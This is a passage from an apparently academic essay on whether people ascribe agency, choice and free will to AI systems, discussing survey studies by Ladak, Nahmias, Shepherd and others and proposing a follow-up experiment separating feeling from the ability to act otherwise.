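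In their own study, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate actual AI systems and other entities. There were 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and each person rated half of the 26. The measure of agency combined the ability to plan and work towards goals with the ability to exercise self-control, which is close to the ability to refrain. AI systems generally scored between inanimate objects and ants. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of them, at about the level of a chicken. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

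### Why respondents ask for feeling

A system can meet List's three conditions, or McCarthy's requirement that it consider alternatives, without feeling anything, so List and McCarthy can ascribe choice to machines when many respondents hesitate to do so. The respondents may hesitate because they confuse agency with responsibility, for which a capacity for guilt or regret seems more relevant. The questions about free will in the questionnaires encourage this confusion, as do the statements about moral and immoral acts in Nahmias and colleagues' scale.

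Shepherd found a clearer sign of such confusion in an experiment with 144 people. The participants read about Jim, whose left hand, which he cannot consciously control, punches a man. When asked whether Jim had decided to throw the punch, those who had read that he was violent gave an average answer of 3.06 out of 6, compared with 2.03 among those who had read that he was peaceful, even though his character has no bearing on whether he controlled the hand. Shepherd thinks that participants wanted to blame the violent Jim and adjusted their other answers to fit.

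Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two judgments do not always go together. In Nahmias and colleagues' second study, describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of their free will but not of their moral responsibility. Ladak and colleagues' participants held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, although they thought no AI system could feel nearly as much as an ant. Figdor and a co-author have proposed that researchers generally treat judgments of free will and responsibility as able to vary independently.

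Respondents may instead have noticed something the definition leaves out. Nahmias and colleagues argue that a free agent's choices must matter to it, and that nothing can matter to a thing that never feels satisfaction or disappointment. The practical test for refraining is to change what is at stake and see whether the system holds back. Their argument seriously challenges this test, because arguably nothing is at stake for a chess program itself, even when it loses its queen.

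But to hold back, a system needs only goals that influence what it does, and goals may be able to do this even if failure doesn't feel bad. The argument gives us more reason to require that a machine have feelings before we resent or praise it than before we say it could have stopped. Respondents may also mean something different from List by "choice". If choosing is conscious by definition, as Vonasch and colleagues' results suggest, people who deny that an unfeeling robot is free may agree with List that freedom depends on choice and deny only that the robot chooses.

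Another version of the wallet experiment could help separate these explanations. Every participant would read that Sal compared keeping the wallet with returning it, and only the description of Sal's feelings would vary. The researchers would ask separately whether Sal could have left the wallet on the table and whether Sal deserved blame or praise. If the unfeeling Sal scored lower only on blame and praise, the definition would match what people mean by being able to act otherwise. If it also scored lower on the question about leaving the wallet, people's idea of being able to act otherwise would include more than the definition does.
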